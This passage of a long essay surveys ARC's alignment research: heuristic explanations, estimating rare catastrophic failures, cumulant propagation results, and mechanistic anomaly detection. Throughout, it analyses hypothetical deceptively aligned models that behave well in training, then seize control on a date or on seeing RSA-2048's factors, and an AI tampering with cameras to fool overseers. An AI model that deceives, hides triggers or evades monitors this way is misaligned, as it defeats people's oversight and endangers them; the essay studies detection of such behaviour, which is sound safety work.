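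A time limit rules out such descriptions. The listing program would run for far longer than the age of the universe, and no polynomial-time verifier could follow it. AlphaZero's program is much faster, but it still takes as long as the original training. Winer therefore suggests a sequence of programs, starting with the shortest, in which each program is longer and runs faster than the one before. Presumably the longer programs would save time by stating some of what AlphaZero had to discover through play.

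A related measure, sophistication, separates structure from noise. The sophistication of a string is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. A million coin tosses have no short description, but there is nothing to understand about them except that they are random. Their set contains all strings of that length, which a tiny program can describe, so their sophistication is low.

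Applied to networks, this would change what a trained network is compared with. A trained network is very atypical among random ones, but it might be a typical draw from some other distribution, which the explanation would describe. Methods that work on typical networks could then work on trained ones too. This would address the problem with the soundness clause more directly than a proof of the conjecture would, because the trained network would be compared with networks that share its known structure.

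AlphaZero also shows that a true and very short description can leave out a lot. If the player had a hidden weakness in some rare position, the same program and seed would still produce its weights, but reading the program and seed would not reveal the weakness. AlphaZero is also unusually easy to describe briefly. A language model has no description this short, because its program would have to include the training text, or at least everything the model learned from it.

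### Two bets

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that the plan's success depends on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, to which he gives less than even odds.

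Christiano bases his case for the first bet on the record of mathematics and physics. He argues that when experiments have given surprising results, people have in essentially every case eventually understood the system well enough for their analysis to agree with the experiment. Such a result might be that simulated billiard balls are found more often on one side of the table, or that a search algorithm expected to succeed 1% of the time succeeds 99% of the time. Neural networks are the exception so far. Researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but they cannot work out the rate by analysing the model. Christiano believes that such models differ from other computations only in being more complex.

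ARC's researchers went through many famous theorems and conjectures and could usually find a simple heuristic argument, but in one important case they could not. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect that one exists for every size divisible by 4, but a naive count suggests that large ones should not exist. Two random rows of length $n$ agree in exactly half their positions with probability about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. At $n = 100$ there are 4,950 pairs of rows, and if these were independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices among all $2^{10{,}000}$ tables would be around $10^{-2400}$. Yet one of size 100 exists, and a construction from finite-field arithmetic explains it. ARC did not find a simple reason why one should exist for every multiple of 4. Under the no-coincidence principle,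 ARC must hold that there is such a reason or that the conjecture is false.

The second bet also draws on the history of mathematics. Mathematicians found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Similarly, ARC expects that a person could explain a hand-written chess program with not much more effort than it took to design the program. Gradient descent now finds much more complex behaviour, so perhaps it could also find the explanations if someone set up the search correctly.

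This analogy supports the second bet only weakly. Mathematicians tend to study phenomena they have some hope of understanding, whereas gradient descent keeps whatever reduces the loss. A behaviour that is easy to find but very hard to explain could still end up in a network, even though it would rarely become a celebrated theorem.

One reader called the plan a bet on P = NP, and Christiano answered that the two are not really related. P = NP would make every accepted string easy to find, but ARC needs explanations only for what training produces, and its search can use information from the training process. The second bet could therefore succeed even if P ≠ NP.

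A proof of the conjecture would support only the first bet. It would establish that explanations exist for one type of coincidence in one type of circuit, which is some evidence that they exist for computations in general, but no evidence that anyone can find them. Since Christiano is already confident about the first bet, a proof would change the overall odds very little. Suppose the first bet has a 90% chance of being right, and the second a 40% chance if the first is. The chance that both are right is then 36%, and certainty about the first would raise it only to 40%. These figures are invented, but any numbers that fit his description give a similar result. A refutation could matter much more, because the second bet can't succeed if the first fails.

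The second bet needs evidence from actual networks, and there is little so far. ARC has published AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks. One of them has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with about 95% accuracy. A network with a trillion parameters is over two billion times as large. Christiano told a reader that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He doubts any other approach to interpretability can do it either. Another reader claimed to have derived the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights, but has kept the code private.

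Winer also admits that ARC has no catalogue of the kinds of structure a network can contain, no settled way of writing them down, and only a partial idea of what to do with a structure once someone has pointed it out. He says ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He thinks good toy examples would be a huge win, and continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

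Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He proposes testing whether a method for finding explanations scales at least as well as training, and ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't.

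## From an explanation to an estimate of rare failures

Even if someone proved a version of the conjecture for trained networks, its verifier would still only accept or reject. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, needs an estimate of how often the system fails. If a model answers a billion queries a day, or 365 billion a year, keeping the chance of a disaster in that year below 1% requires a rate of disastrous failures under about 3 per 100 trillion queries.

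Besides an explanation, estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires a way for a computer to recognise one. ARC therefore imagines a catastrophe detector, such as a group of trusted models with plenty of time to examine each output. The estimate also requires a description of the inputs the model will receive and an algorithm that turns all this into a probability. The detector may be too slow to check every output in everyday use, so developers would use it in advance. They would search for kinds of input with a high estimated probability of catastrophe, then train the model to lower it. A clever enough model might fool the detector, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

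### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how structure could help. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. Suppose also that the structure of the model and the detector shows that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then $(10^{-6})^3 = 10^{-18}$. Random sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs to find one catastrophe, but measuring each condition separately would take about a million runs, or 3 million for all three.

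Three million runs, a million per condition, is a bare minimum. In a million runs, each condition comes up once on average, and about 37% of the time it never comes up. About three-quarters of the time, at least one of the three counts will be zero, which makes the estimate zero. A hundred million runs per condition, or 300 million in total, would give the answer to within about 17%. Direct sampling would need about $3 \times 10^{19}$ runs for the same precision, which is about $10^{11}$ times as many.

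The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate, and measuring each one separately would not reveal the mistake. The explanation therefore has to give good grounds for treating them as independent.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's general version of this idea is the matching sampling principle. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights θ, followed by the detector, so that its average output is the probability of a catastrophe. The principle holds that every architecture has an estimator that works for all possible weights. For each θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ itself, with which the estimator meets three requirements for every number $N$:

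- It takes no longer than running the network about $N$ times.
- Its squared error is no larger than one would expect from averaging $N$ random runs:

$$\left(\text{estimate} - \mathbb{E}[M_\theta(x)]\right)^2 \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}[M_\theta(x)]}{N}.$$

- It is mechanistic, meaning that it never assumes that outputs it hasn't computed resemble those it has.

The last requirement has no formal definition yet. ARC illustrates it with a network that takes $n$ bits as input, where a crude analysis of the weights predicts an average output of 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Extrapolating from these samples would give an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator must output $100/2^n$, because it has found nothing in the network's structure that connects those 100 inputs to the rest. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short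 explanation, which the estimator needs to give the right answer.

This caution is meant to guard against a model that behaves well only when someone is looking. ARC expects the estimator to keep up with sampling even though the caution seems to put it at a disadvantage. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs, where a crude analysis predicts 50%. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and by luck 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The explanation then only has to identify the 90 irrelevant bits. Nothing explains why the share is 49% rather than 50%, but the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations and count the 1s. If it has time for only 512, it can count those and assume 50% for the others. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give. Because this advantage over sampling is small, ARC aims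 only to match sampling in general.

The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the average output and the estimator could copy it. ARC closes the loophole by splitting the input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. The estimator has to give the average over $x$ for a randomly chosen context, and the accuracy requirement applies on average over contexts. With a context of 100 bits there are $2^{100}$ averages, far too many for the explanation to list.

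A second version concerns finding the explanation. Under this version, every training algorithm has a corresponding explaining algorithm that is given the same random choices, takes at most a constant factor longer, and produces an explanation that works on average. If explaining takes as much compute as training, the total compute doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

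For rare events, though, the accuracy requirement is very weak. If a catastrophe has probability $p$, the variance is about $p$, so the principle allows a squared error of $p/N$. An estimate of zero has a squared error of $p^2$, which is within the limit whenever $p$ is below about $1/N$. With a budget of a million runs, an estimator could estimate zero for every failure rarer than one in a million and still match sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on all networks will do far better on highly structured ones, including trained networks, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

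### Estimating without samples

ARC's main success so far concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron receives the outputs of the whole previous layer. Given one network's weights, the task is to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs. Their method, cumulant propagation, computes a summary of each layer's activity from the summary of the layer before, without running any inputs through the network.

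The first step is easy because each neuron in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs. That sum is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and a variance of about 2 for the weights used here. After ReLU, the output has mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. The next layer's neurons compute weighted sums of these outputs, so the mean of each sum follows directly from the output means and the weights.

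After that, the calculation is only approximate. A sum of hundreds of small contributions is only approximately normally distributed, and different neurons are slightly correlated. Cumulants are numbers that describe these details. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The algorithm keeps the cumulants up to some order $K$. It can carry them through the weights exactly, and through the activation function by approximating that function with a polynomial. At the last layer, it reads off the mean.

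The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, but a neuron's own variance does not, so a formula that drops small terms is accurate for the covariance and poor for the variance. Wu and colleagues therefore treat repeated neurons separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped shrinking with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

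With the corrections, the mean squared error falls like $1/n^K$ for width $n$. For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues proved that their best version needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling for the same accuracy, once the target error is small enough. They tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, using up to 17 billion samples to establish the right answers. At width 256, the best versions compared with sampling as follows:

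| Hidden layers | Result for the same amount of computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times lower error |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times lower error |
| 8 | worse than sampling once $K$ reaches 4 |

The method is weakest on deep networks. Its error seems to grow like $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers, so at $K = 3$ doubling the depth multiplies the error by eight, whereas the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. The comparison also counts arithmetic operations, and the current code does less well when measured by running time, though it still beats sampling at two hidden layers.

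The experiment most relevant to safety tested estimates of rare events. Wu and colleagues took networks with four hidden layers and replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 only when a neuron's sum exceeds 3. The average output is then the probability of crossing the threshold. Using as much compute as 5,695 samples would take, cumulant propagation estimated probabilities of around 2 in a million with a typical error below 30%. With the same compute, sampling does worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation outperformed all the alternatives down to probabilities of around 2 in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times lower than that limit for sampling. Below this, no method did much better than guessing zero.

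The result is impressive, but the probabilities it reaches are still far above the 3 in 100 trillion that must be estimated for the busy model. If cumulant propagation could always reach probabilities 100 times lower than sampling can with the same compute, that estimate would still take as much compute as several hundred billion runs. Nobody has shown that the advantage holds at that scale, or for anything like a language model.

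### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

To get past the problem with depth, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest in May 2026. ARC said in its announcement that it was very confident its methods could be improved. Contestants write an algorithm that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the network's average outputs within a fixed limit on computation. They may use sampling, although ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid it.

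The warm-up round used networks with 8 hidden layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase went up to 32 layers at width 256, and the second used 16 layers at width 1,024. AIcrowd planned to announce the results on 1 October, but submissions stayed open until 17 October. Final results do not appear to be available as of early December 2026.

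The methods that some contestants have described don't yet support ARC's expectation. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), a first-phase entry, ran every network on the same carefully chosen set of inputs, which is closer to sampling than to mechanistic estimation. Its squared error was about 2.7 times lower than that of random sampling. The entry's headline figure of 4.2 includes a bonus for unused computing budget. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a second-phase entry, mixes three parts covariance propagation (cumulant propagation with $K = 2$) with one part sampling.

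These entries may not be representative. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey by one of the participants, cites a contestant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than the contestant's own. Almost none of their authors had published a description.

### Whether any of this needs the conjecture

The theorems about random networks do not assume the conjecture, so they would still hold if it were refuted. A random network has no learned structure to describe, so the explanation π is empty. The theorems show that a mechanistic estimator can beat sampling in this case, but they provide no evidence that explanations exist for networks with learned structure.

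The matching sampling principle has more in common with the conjecture, since both assume that a large enough surprise must have a structural reason. But a proof of the conjecture would provide a verifier for property P, not an estimator. The principle doesn't obviously imply the conjecture either. Suppose an estimator is used to predict how often a circuit sends an input ending in $n$ zeros to an output ending in $n$ zeros. The frequency is about $2^{-n}$ for a typical circuit and exactly 0 for one with property P. An estimator could return 0 for both kinds of circuit, without distinguishing them, and still match sampling with fewer than about $2^n$ runs (about $10^{30}$ at $n = 100$).

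The two also differ in whether they must check the explanation. The conjecture's verifier has to reject every string for 99% of random circuits, whereas ARC allows the estimator to accept its explanation unchecked. One reason is that training might try many random weights and keep a set that is extreme by luck. An algorithm with access to the training process could report this in the explanation, but nothing in the finished weights would prove it. ARC thinks that checking such claims would multiply the estimator's computation by the number of parameters, which is a trillion for a large model. Without the check, the estimate's reliability depends on the process that produced the explanation.

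Explanations become necessary once training has shaped the weights, and ARC has far fewer results for this case. Its 2025 post describes work on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. Cumulant propagation may fail even there, because it drops high-order cumulants, and training can make those the most important ones. ARC's solution is to record certain tables of coefficients during training and supply them as the explanation. At the time of the post, its researchers had only partly worked out how to compute the average output from these tables. Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to train a tiny network to imitate another network. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the method's guarantees hold only for random weights.

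### Facts about the data

All the results above assume normally distributed inputs. Real users' inputs aren't normally distributed, and no analysis of a model's weights can show how often users ask for help with homework. We have to learn that from observation, which seems to conflict with the ban on trusting samples. Mike Winer answers, in the Alignment Research Center's overview of its work, that training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people and quite possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the world in this way. On this view, we can learn about the data from samples as long as the analysis of the model is mechanistic.

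A one-dimensional example shows what this can achieve. Suppose a model fails whenever a certain input exceeds 4. The input is normally distributed with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0, so the failure rate is about 1 in 32,000. A thousand samples will probably contain no failures, but they are enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.03, and the failure rate calculated from that estimate is typically within 13% of the truth.

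This works only because the shape of the distribution is known. If the input instead followed a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance, the true failure rate would be about 1 in 560, roughly 56 times the rate under the normal distribution. The difference might not be obvious from a thousand samples. We would understand the model equally well in both cases, and the error would come entirely from assuming the wrong input distribution.

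ARC recommends David Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plan. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, thinks the plan is most likely to fail on facts learned from data. Matolcsi sees no clear line between facts that an explanation must take as given, such as "Obama" following "Barack", and facts that it must explain, such as the model's good behaviour.

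ARC's approach at the time was to avoid drawing a line by having an automatic search explain the most important things first, until it ran out of computing budget. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define "important" correctly. For example, a model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its budget deriving Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, and never reach the part of the model that plans a deception. Without that reward, the search might stop at "the model behaves well".

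Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan had changed and now takes only facts about the data as given. The search no longer chooses which of the model's behaviours to explain, and instead tries to describe all the structure that training has put into the weights. The estimator handles the countless unstructured details by spending more time on them, as it did with the 1,024 combinations of ten bits. Christiano acknowledges that this makes the plan look much more ambitious and shifts the difficulty to its earlier steps.

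The reply draws a clear line in principle, but Christiano concedes that we must still choose which facts to learn from the data. He proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, since the model learned by reducing that loss and so can't have picked up anything more. The same method would cover facts about outside tools, such as the fact that a calculator gives correct answers.

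This may be enough to catch a model that plans to deceive, because such a model can act only on patterns it has learned. It is less convincing for accidental failures. Matolcsi imagines a model that goes wrong when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unkind and extremely unnecessary at once. Suppose each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If they are independent, all three occur together in about 8 of every trillion prompts. If they always occur together, the rate is 1 in 5,000, which is 25 million times as high. The correct rate depends on how people write, and the model may never have learned it, because such rare prompts hardly affect the loss. According to Matolcsi, ARC holds that an estimate need not draw on more information than the model has learned. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but doesn't see how the estimates could then help much in predicting everyday misbehaviour.

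### Errors and triggers at very small probabilities

Small errors in describing a network turn into large errors in the estimated probability of rare events. Suppose a failure happens when a normally distributed quantity exceeds a threshold, and an estimator overstates its standard deviation by 5%. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, the estimated probability is 25% too high. At five standard deviations, it is more than three times too high. Underestimating the standard deviation is worse for safety, since it makes a dangerous model look safe.

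ARC's first experiments on language models were discouraging in this respect. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) tested ways to estimate how often a transformer with one to four layers picks a particular rare token next, given random inputs of a certain kind. As ARC's *low probability estimation in language models* explains, the paper compared two approaches. Importance sampling oversamples the inputs that are likely to produce the token, then corrects for the oversampling. Activation extrapolation, which is closer to ARC's ideas, extrapolates to the rare cases from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Importance sampling did better, and Matolcsi counts this as a negative but not conclusive result for ARC's approach.

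Importance sampling relies on finding inputs that cause the failure, but a deceptively aligned model might wait for a signal that the testers don't think of. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure could be extremely rare in tests and then become common once the world changes. Testers who suspect this particular trigger can easily include it by writing prompts dated 2032.

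Christiano has suggested a much harder case. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody knows. A model could behave well until it sees the two factors, and then attempt a coup. Nobody can write a test prompt that contains them, and two randomly chosen numbers of the right length would be the factors with a probability of roughly $10^{-616}$. Even if an estimator correctly included this possibility, its contribution to the estimate would be far smaller than the estimator's errors, and training the model to lower the estimate would almost certainly leave this behavior in place.

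ARC responds that the search for dangerous inputs must also cover distributions that nobody can sample from, such as "prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048". On that distribution the trigger is always present, so the probability of a coup is large. But the estimator would have to work out from the weights alone how the model reacts to two numbers that nobody has ever seen. When Matolcsi wrote in 2025, he knew of no proposal for how to do this.

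## From a mechanism to a motive

We can estimate how often a model fails on given inputs without knowing what it aims for. Deceptive alignment is harder to identify because its definition refers to what a model expects and what it aims for. The conjecture refers only to circuits, strings, a fast verifier and a property of inputs and outputs, so it has no terms for expectations or aims. A version for trained networks with low loss would add only an average of prediction errors. A proof would therefore apply equally to networks with good aims, bad aims or no aims.

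### Two models with the same training loss

Suppose two assistants are trained on data from days 1 to 40 and produce the same output for every training input. The honest one works out the answer and gives it. The other first checks whether day 50 has arrived. Before day 50, it works out the answer in the same way and gives it, but from then on it tries to seize control. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast about AI safety research, put a case like this to ARC's Mark Xu in 2023.

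The two models have the same training loss because their outputs are the same. Suppose someone has proved a version of the conjecture in which the surprising property is low training loss. Both models have this property, so both have an accepted explanation string. The honest model's string might describe the steps from question to answer. The waiting model's string might describe the same steps and add that the date check always gave the same result in training. The verifier has to accept both, because the waiting model also has low loss and rejecting it for being dangerous would violate the completeness clause.

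Someone who could read the strings might notice the date check, but an honest model can have one too, such as a tax assistant that switches to new tax tables on day 50. In both cases, an explanation of the low training loss need only include the fact that the check always gave the same result during training, because nothing after day 50 affects that loss. The explanation can therefore leave out the only part of the program where the tax assistant and the waiting model differ. ARC's plan to describe all learned structure would cover that part, but the conjecture doesn't require such a description.

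A real deceptive model might not have a separate dangerous part to find. In the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano imagines a model that predicts videos and chooses its outputs to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. During training, it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. The same planning machinery produces good behaviour in training and bad behaviour later. An honest predictor could also contain planning machinery, since it has to predict people who make plans. Mike Winer similarly argues in ARC's overview of its work that deceptive alignment lies in how a model's components interact, so someone who examined one neuron at a time would never find it.

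### Whether a complete account would reveal the motive

An explanation that covered every step from input to output, for every possible input, would be enough to determine what the waiting model does on day 50 and what the paperclip model does once it can get away with more. For many purposes, this would be as useful as knowing the motive.

Christiano takes roughly this view in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*. He expects that the word "trying" will never appear in the output of ARC's tools, and that nobody will need it. If a chess program sometimes chooses not to play well, a good estimator will give it a lower chance of winning those games. To catch a takeover, one could estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. That probability should rise sharply when the model starts an attempt.

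This replaces a question about motives with one about consequences, but someone still has to choose the right consequences to ask about. Another reader argued that no analysis of a model can make that choice, because alignment is a relation between the model, people's intentions and the situation. For example, whether an employee did what a manager intended depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and whether the employee could have asked. A computation has countless valid summaries, and nothing in the computation identifies the one that separates manipulation from help. The reader accepted that explanations could give strong assurance about narrower matters, such as whether a system took an irreversible action without confirmation.

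The objection is strong for everyday helpfulness but weaker for a coup, which almost any reading of the developers' intentions would rule out. Christiano concedes a more serious gap for safety, which is that a model might take over in a way that people would not notice even if they investigated. Questions about what investigators would find would then get reassuring answers. He suggests asking what they would find if they shut down all AI systems at the most damning moment, but considers even this far from foolproof. He thinks ARC will eventually have to refer to the causes of what people observe, not just the observations. He has some ideas about how to do this, but calls them "far from a complete story".

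### The diamond and the cameras

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is what ARC calls the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out about the world, rather than what people would conclude from their instruments. ARC's standard example is a diamond in a vault with several cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show if the diamond's owners carry out a given plan. The owners want a plan that keeps the diamond in the vault, but they can only check whether it appears on camera, so a plan that tampers with the cameras looks just as good. Xu explains that the diamond stands for people who are alive and well, and the cameras for whatever evidence we have of this.

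ARC's main proposal is mechanistic anomaly detection, which doesn't require anyone to define tampering or deception. It has three steps:

1. Collect training cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation π, based on the model's weights, of why the model predicts these pictures. They need explaining because they are so specific: millions of pixels form a diamond, the cameras agree from different angles, and the picture stays the same over time. Suppose π is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms.
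3. When the model predicts the diamond on camera in a new case, check whether π accounts for this prediction. If it doesn't, flag the case.

Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, so π no longer applies. The picture is now stable because the thief made an object that reflects light in the same way. Tampering with the cameras also breaks π, because the picture no longer comes from light in the vault. ARC argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test. The atoms of a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement.

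Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs or outputs. Xu compares it to a factory that throws out any widget whose measurements are far from the average. A mechanistic detector looks at how the model arrived at its output, so it can pass a strange input that the model handles in the usual way and flag an ordinary one that the model handles in a new way.

Christiano hopes that the same method would catch the paperclip model. During training, its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be accurate stays fixed. Once it starts acting on its plan, its answers vary with what would help that plan. The detector would flag the change, and the developers could shut the model down and retrain it on that case. He adds that this may not be enough if even a short shutdown would cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can tell what the right answer would have been.

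### Which reasons count as normal

A real model may predict a stable picture for thousands of reasons, and the training cases may include some tampering that nobody noticed. ARC deals with both problems by choosing a number ε larger than the share of training cases that could involve tampering. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least a fraction $1-ε$ of the training cases might be the full set of good reasons. The detector passes a new case only if every such set accounts for that case.

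Here is an example with four reasons and three choices of ε:

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of training cases | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.02% | ε = 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | pass | pass | pass |
| A locked door stops the thief | 9.94% | pass | pass | pass |
| A special mount holds it during an earthquake | 0.05% | flag | pass | pass |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.01% | flag | flag | pass |

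Only the middle value of ε gives the right answer in every row. If ε is too large, rare but harmless reasons cause false alarms, and if it is too small, tampering counts as normal. To choose ε well, developers need a good estimate of how common undetected tampering is. ARC also describes an extreme case in which a billion equally common harmless reasons account for the stable picture and ε is one in a billion. A set can then leave out any one of the reasons, so the detector flags everything. ARC considers such false alarms manageable.

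Xu told Filan that he did not quite know how developers could be sure their training cases were clean. One idea is to start from an untrained model, whose random actions could not hack every sensor. Developers would then check whether the diamond appears for the same reasons when the trained model is acting.

### A model that was always waiting

Filan objected that the waiting model does nothing new on day 50. It consults the same plan every day, and on that day the plan calls for a takeover. Xu replied that an explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies. The detector can flag this without predicting what the model is about to do.

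David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, is not convinced that this works for a more sophisticated schemer. Such a model always does whatever best serves its long-term power. It helps people in training and later betrays them for that same reason, so the betrayal arguably happens for the usual reason. The model might also have taken small subversive actions during training that nobody noticed, which would make subversion part of its normal behaviour.

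Xu and Matolcsi describe the mechanism at different levels of detail. Suppose the model estimates its chance of getting away with a coup and attempts one when the estimate exceeds 90%. In training, the estimate never went above 60%. The 90% rule applies before and after the betrayal, as Matolcsi's objection suggests, but it does not by itself explain why the model never attempted a coup in training. A full explanation also needs the fact that the estimate stayed below 90%, which stops being true at the moment of betrayal. Xu's reply therefore seems right in principle, provided that the explanation is this detailed and the training cases are clean.

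This detail leads to more false alarms, because a large model contains many quantities that stayed within some range during training. Xu gives the example of a model that has only seen dates before 2024. He thinks false alarms are manageable as long as new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. With a million clean training cases, he expects a false alarm in about one case per million, because anything more common would already have appeared in training.

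This is right for a single mechanism, but many rare mechanisms together can cause far more false alarms. Suppose there are 100,000 harmless mechanisms, each occurring in one case per million. About 37% of them will be missing from the training cases, and these will cause false alarms in 3.7% of new cases. A model that answers a billion queries a day would set off 37 million false alarms on the first day, rather than the thousand Xu's estimate implies. The number would fall over time, since Xu would have people inspect each flagged case and add harmless mechanisms to an approved list. But they would have to be able to tell which cases are harmless, and successful tampering would fool them.

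### Harmless novelty

False alarms are a bigger problem when the world changes, because people will want powerful models to solve new problems in new ways. If a meteor were heading for Earth, Xu would want an AI to do something unprecedented to deflect it, but not to start a rebellion while everyone was distracted. The detector should flag only the rebellion, even though both actions would be new.

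In Matolcsi's example, a thief sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond, the AI shoots them down with its own nanobots, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this and exclude tampering. He expects false alarms even when a thief brings an unfamiliar type of drill, whereas others at ARC thought only something more outlandish would cause them. No one can settle this disagreement without a working algorithm.

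In its 2022 post, ARC already called this a more severe problem than rare reasons. The post suggests that for deceptive alignment, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for human review. That isn't acceptable for an AI that has to protect people from new threats. Xu therefore proposes a narrower test. The detector would check only the last part of the causal chain, from the diamond to the picture, so the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason but may be in the vault for any reason.

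To find where this last part begins, ARC uses a second sensor, such as a scale under the diamond. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the training cases, so each sensor detects it half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would detect it in 25% of cases. But both detect it in 50%, because the diamond causes both readings. Tampering normally has to falsify each sensor's reading separately.

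Xu illustrates the test with five levers that cost $1 each to pull. The first three build a wall that stops the thief. The fourth makes the camera show a diamond, and the fifth makes the scale show a diamond's weight. Someone who looks for the cheapest plan that satisfies both sensors will choose tampering, which costs $2 instead of $3. The detector flags a plan if it can find an explanation that meets three conditions:

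- It accounts for nearly all of the agreement between the sensors in training, say 99.9%.
- It accounts for each sensor's reading under the new plan, taken separately.
- It does not account for the two sensors detecting a diamond together.

The wall passes this test. An explanation of either reading has to include both the wall keeping the diamond in place and the link from the diamond to both sensors, because this link produced the agreement in training. The agreement under the new plan then follows, even though nobody has built a wall before. Tampering fails the test because the fourth lever accounts for one reading and the fifth for the other, and nothing in training forces the explanation to combine them. This requires an unusual notion of explanation, in which one can account for two readings separately without accounting for both at once. Xu acknowledged that this sounds absurd.

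Filan pointed out that tampering can have a common cause too: the AI's wish to make the diamond appear safe. If the AI is good at getting what it wants, this wish explains both readings and their agreement. Xu answered that an explanation must include the detailed steps, since wanting something does not make it happen, but he admitted he found this area confusing. His answer means that the test for bad motives works only if explanations may not appeal to motives. Christiano makes a similar distinction in the 2022 post. What he calls a teleological explanation accounts for a model's predictions by saying that training made them match reality. ARC wants an explanation that describes how the weights produce those predictions.

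This distinction is harder to maintain when an AI acts through others. In Matolcsi's simpler version of the test, one deletes part of the AI's plan and looks at the predicted pictures. If the AI protects the diamond honestly, half the plan may let the thief take it, but both cameras will show that it is gone. If the AI tampers with the cameras, half the plan may falsify only one camera's picture. But if the AI hires people to do the tampering, half the plan will probably lead to either no tampering or complete tampering, and the pictures will match in both cases. ARC would then have to delete parts of the explanation rather than the plan, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera". Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An explanation of honest protection also relies on facts such as gravity staying constant, and he has no idea what the cameras would show if one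 deleted those.

The test can also flag an honest AI. If the thief tries to tamper with the cameras and the AI defends them, carrying out only half of the AI's plan leaves some cameras unprotected. The cameras' pictures then don't match, so the detector flags the plan. When Matolcsi wrote in 2025, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

### When two mechanisms look the same

Mechanistic anomaly detection assumes that an efficient algorithm can tell different mechanisms apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines this assumption using prime numbers. Fermat's test for whether $n$ is prime picks a random number $a$ and checks whether $a^n$ leaves the same remainder as $a$ when divided by $n$. Primes pass for every $a$, but so do some other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$, which passes because 2, 10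 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all divide 560. A number can pass because it is prime or because its factors happen to have this property, and the test doesn't show which.

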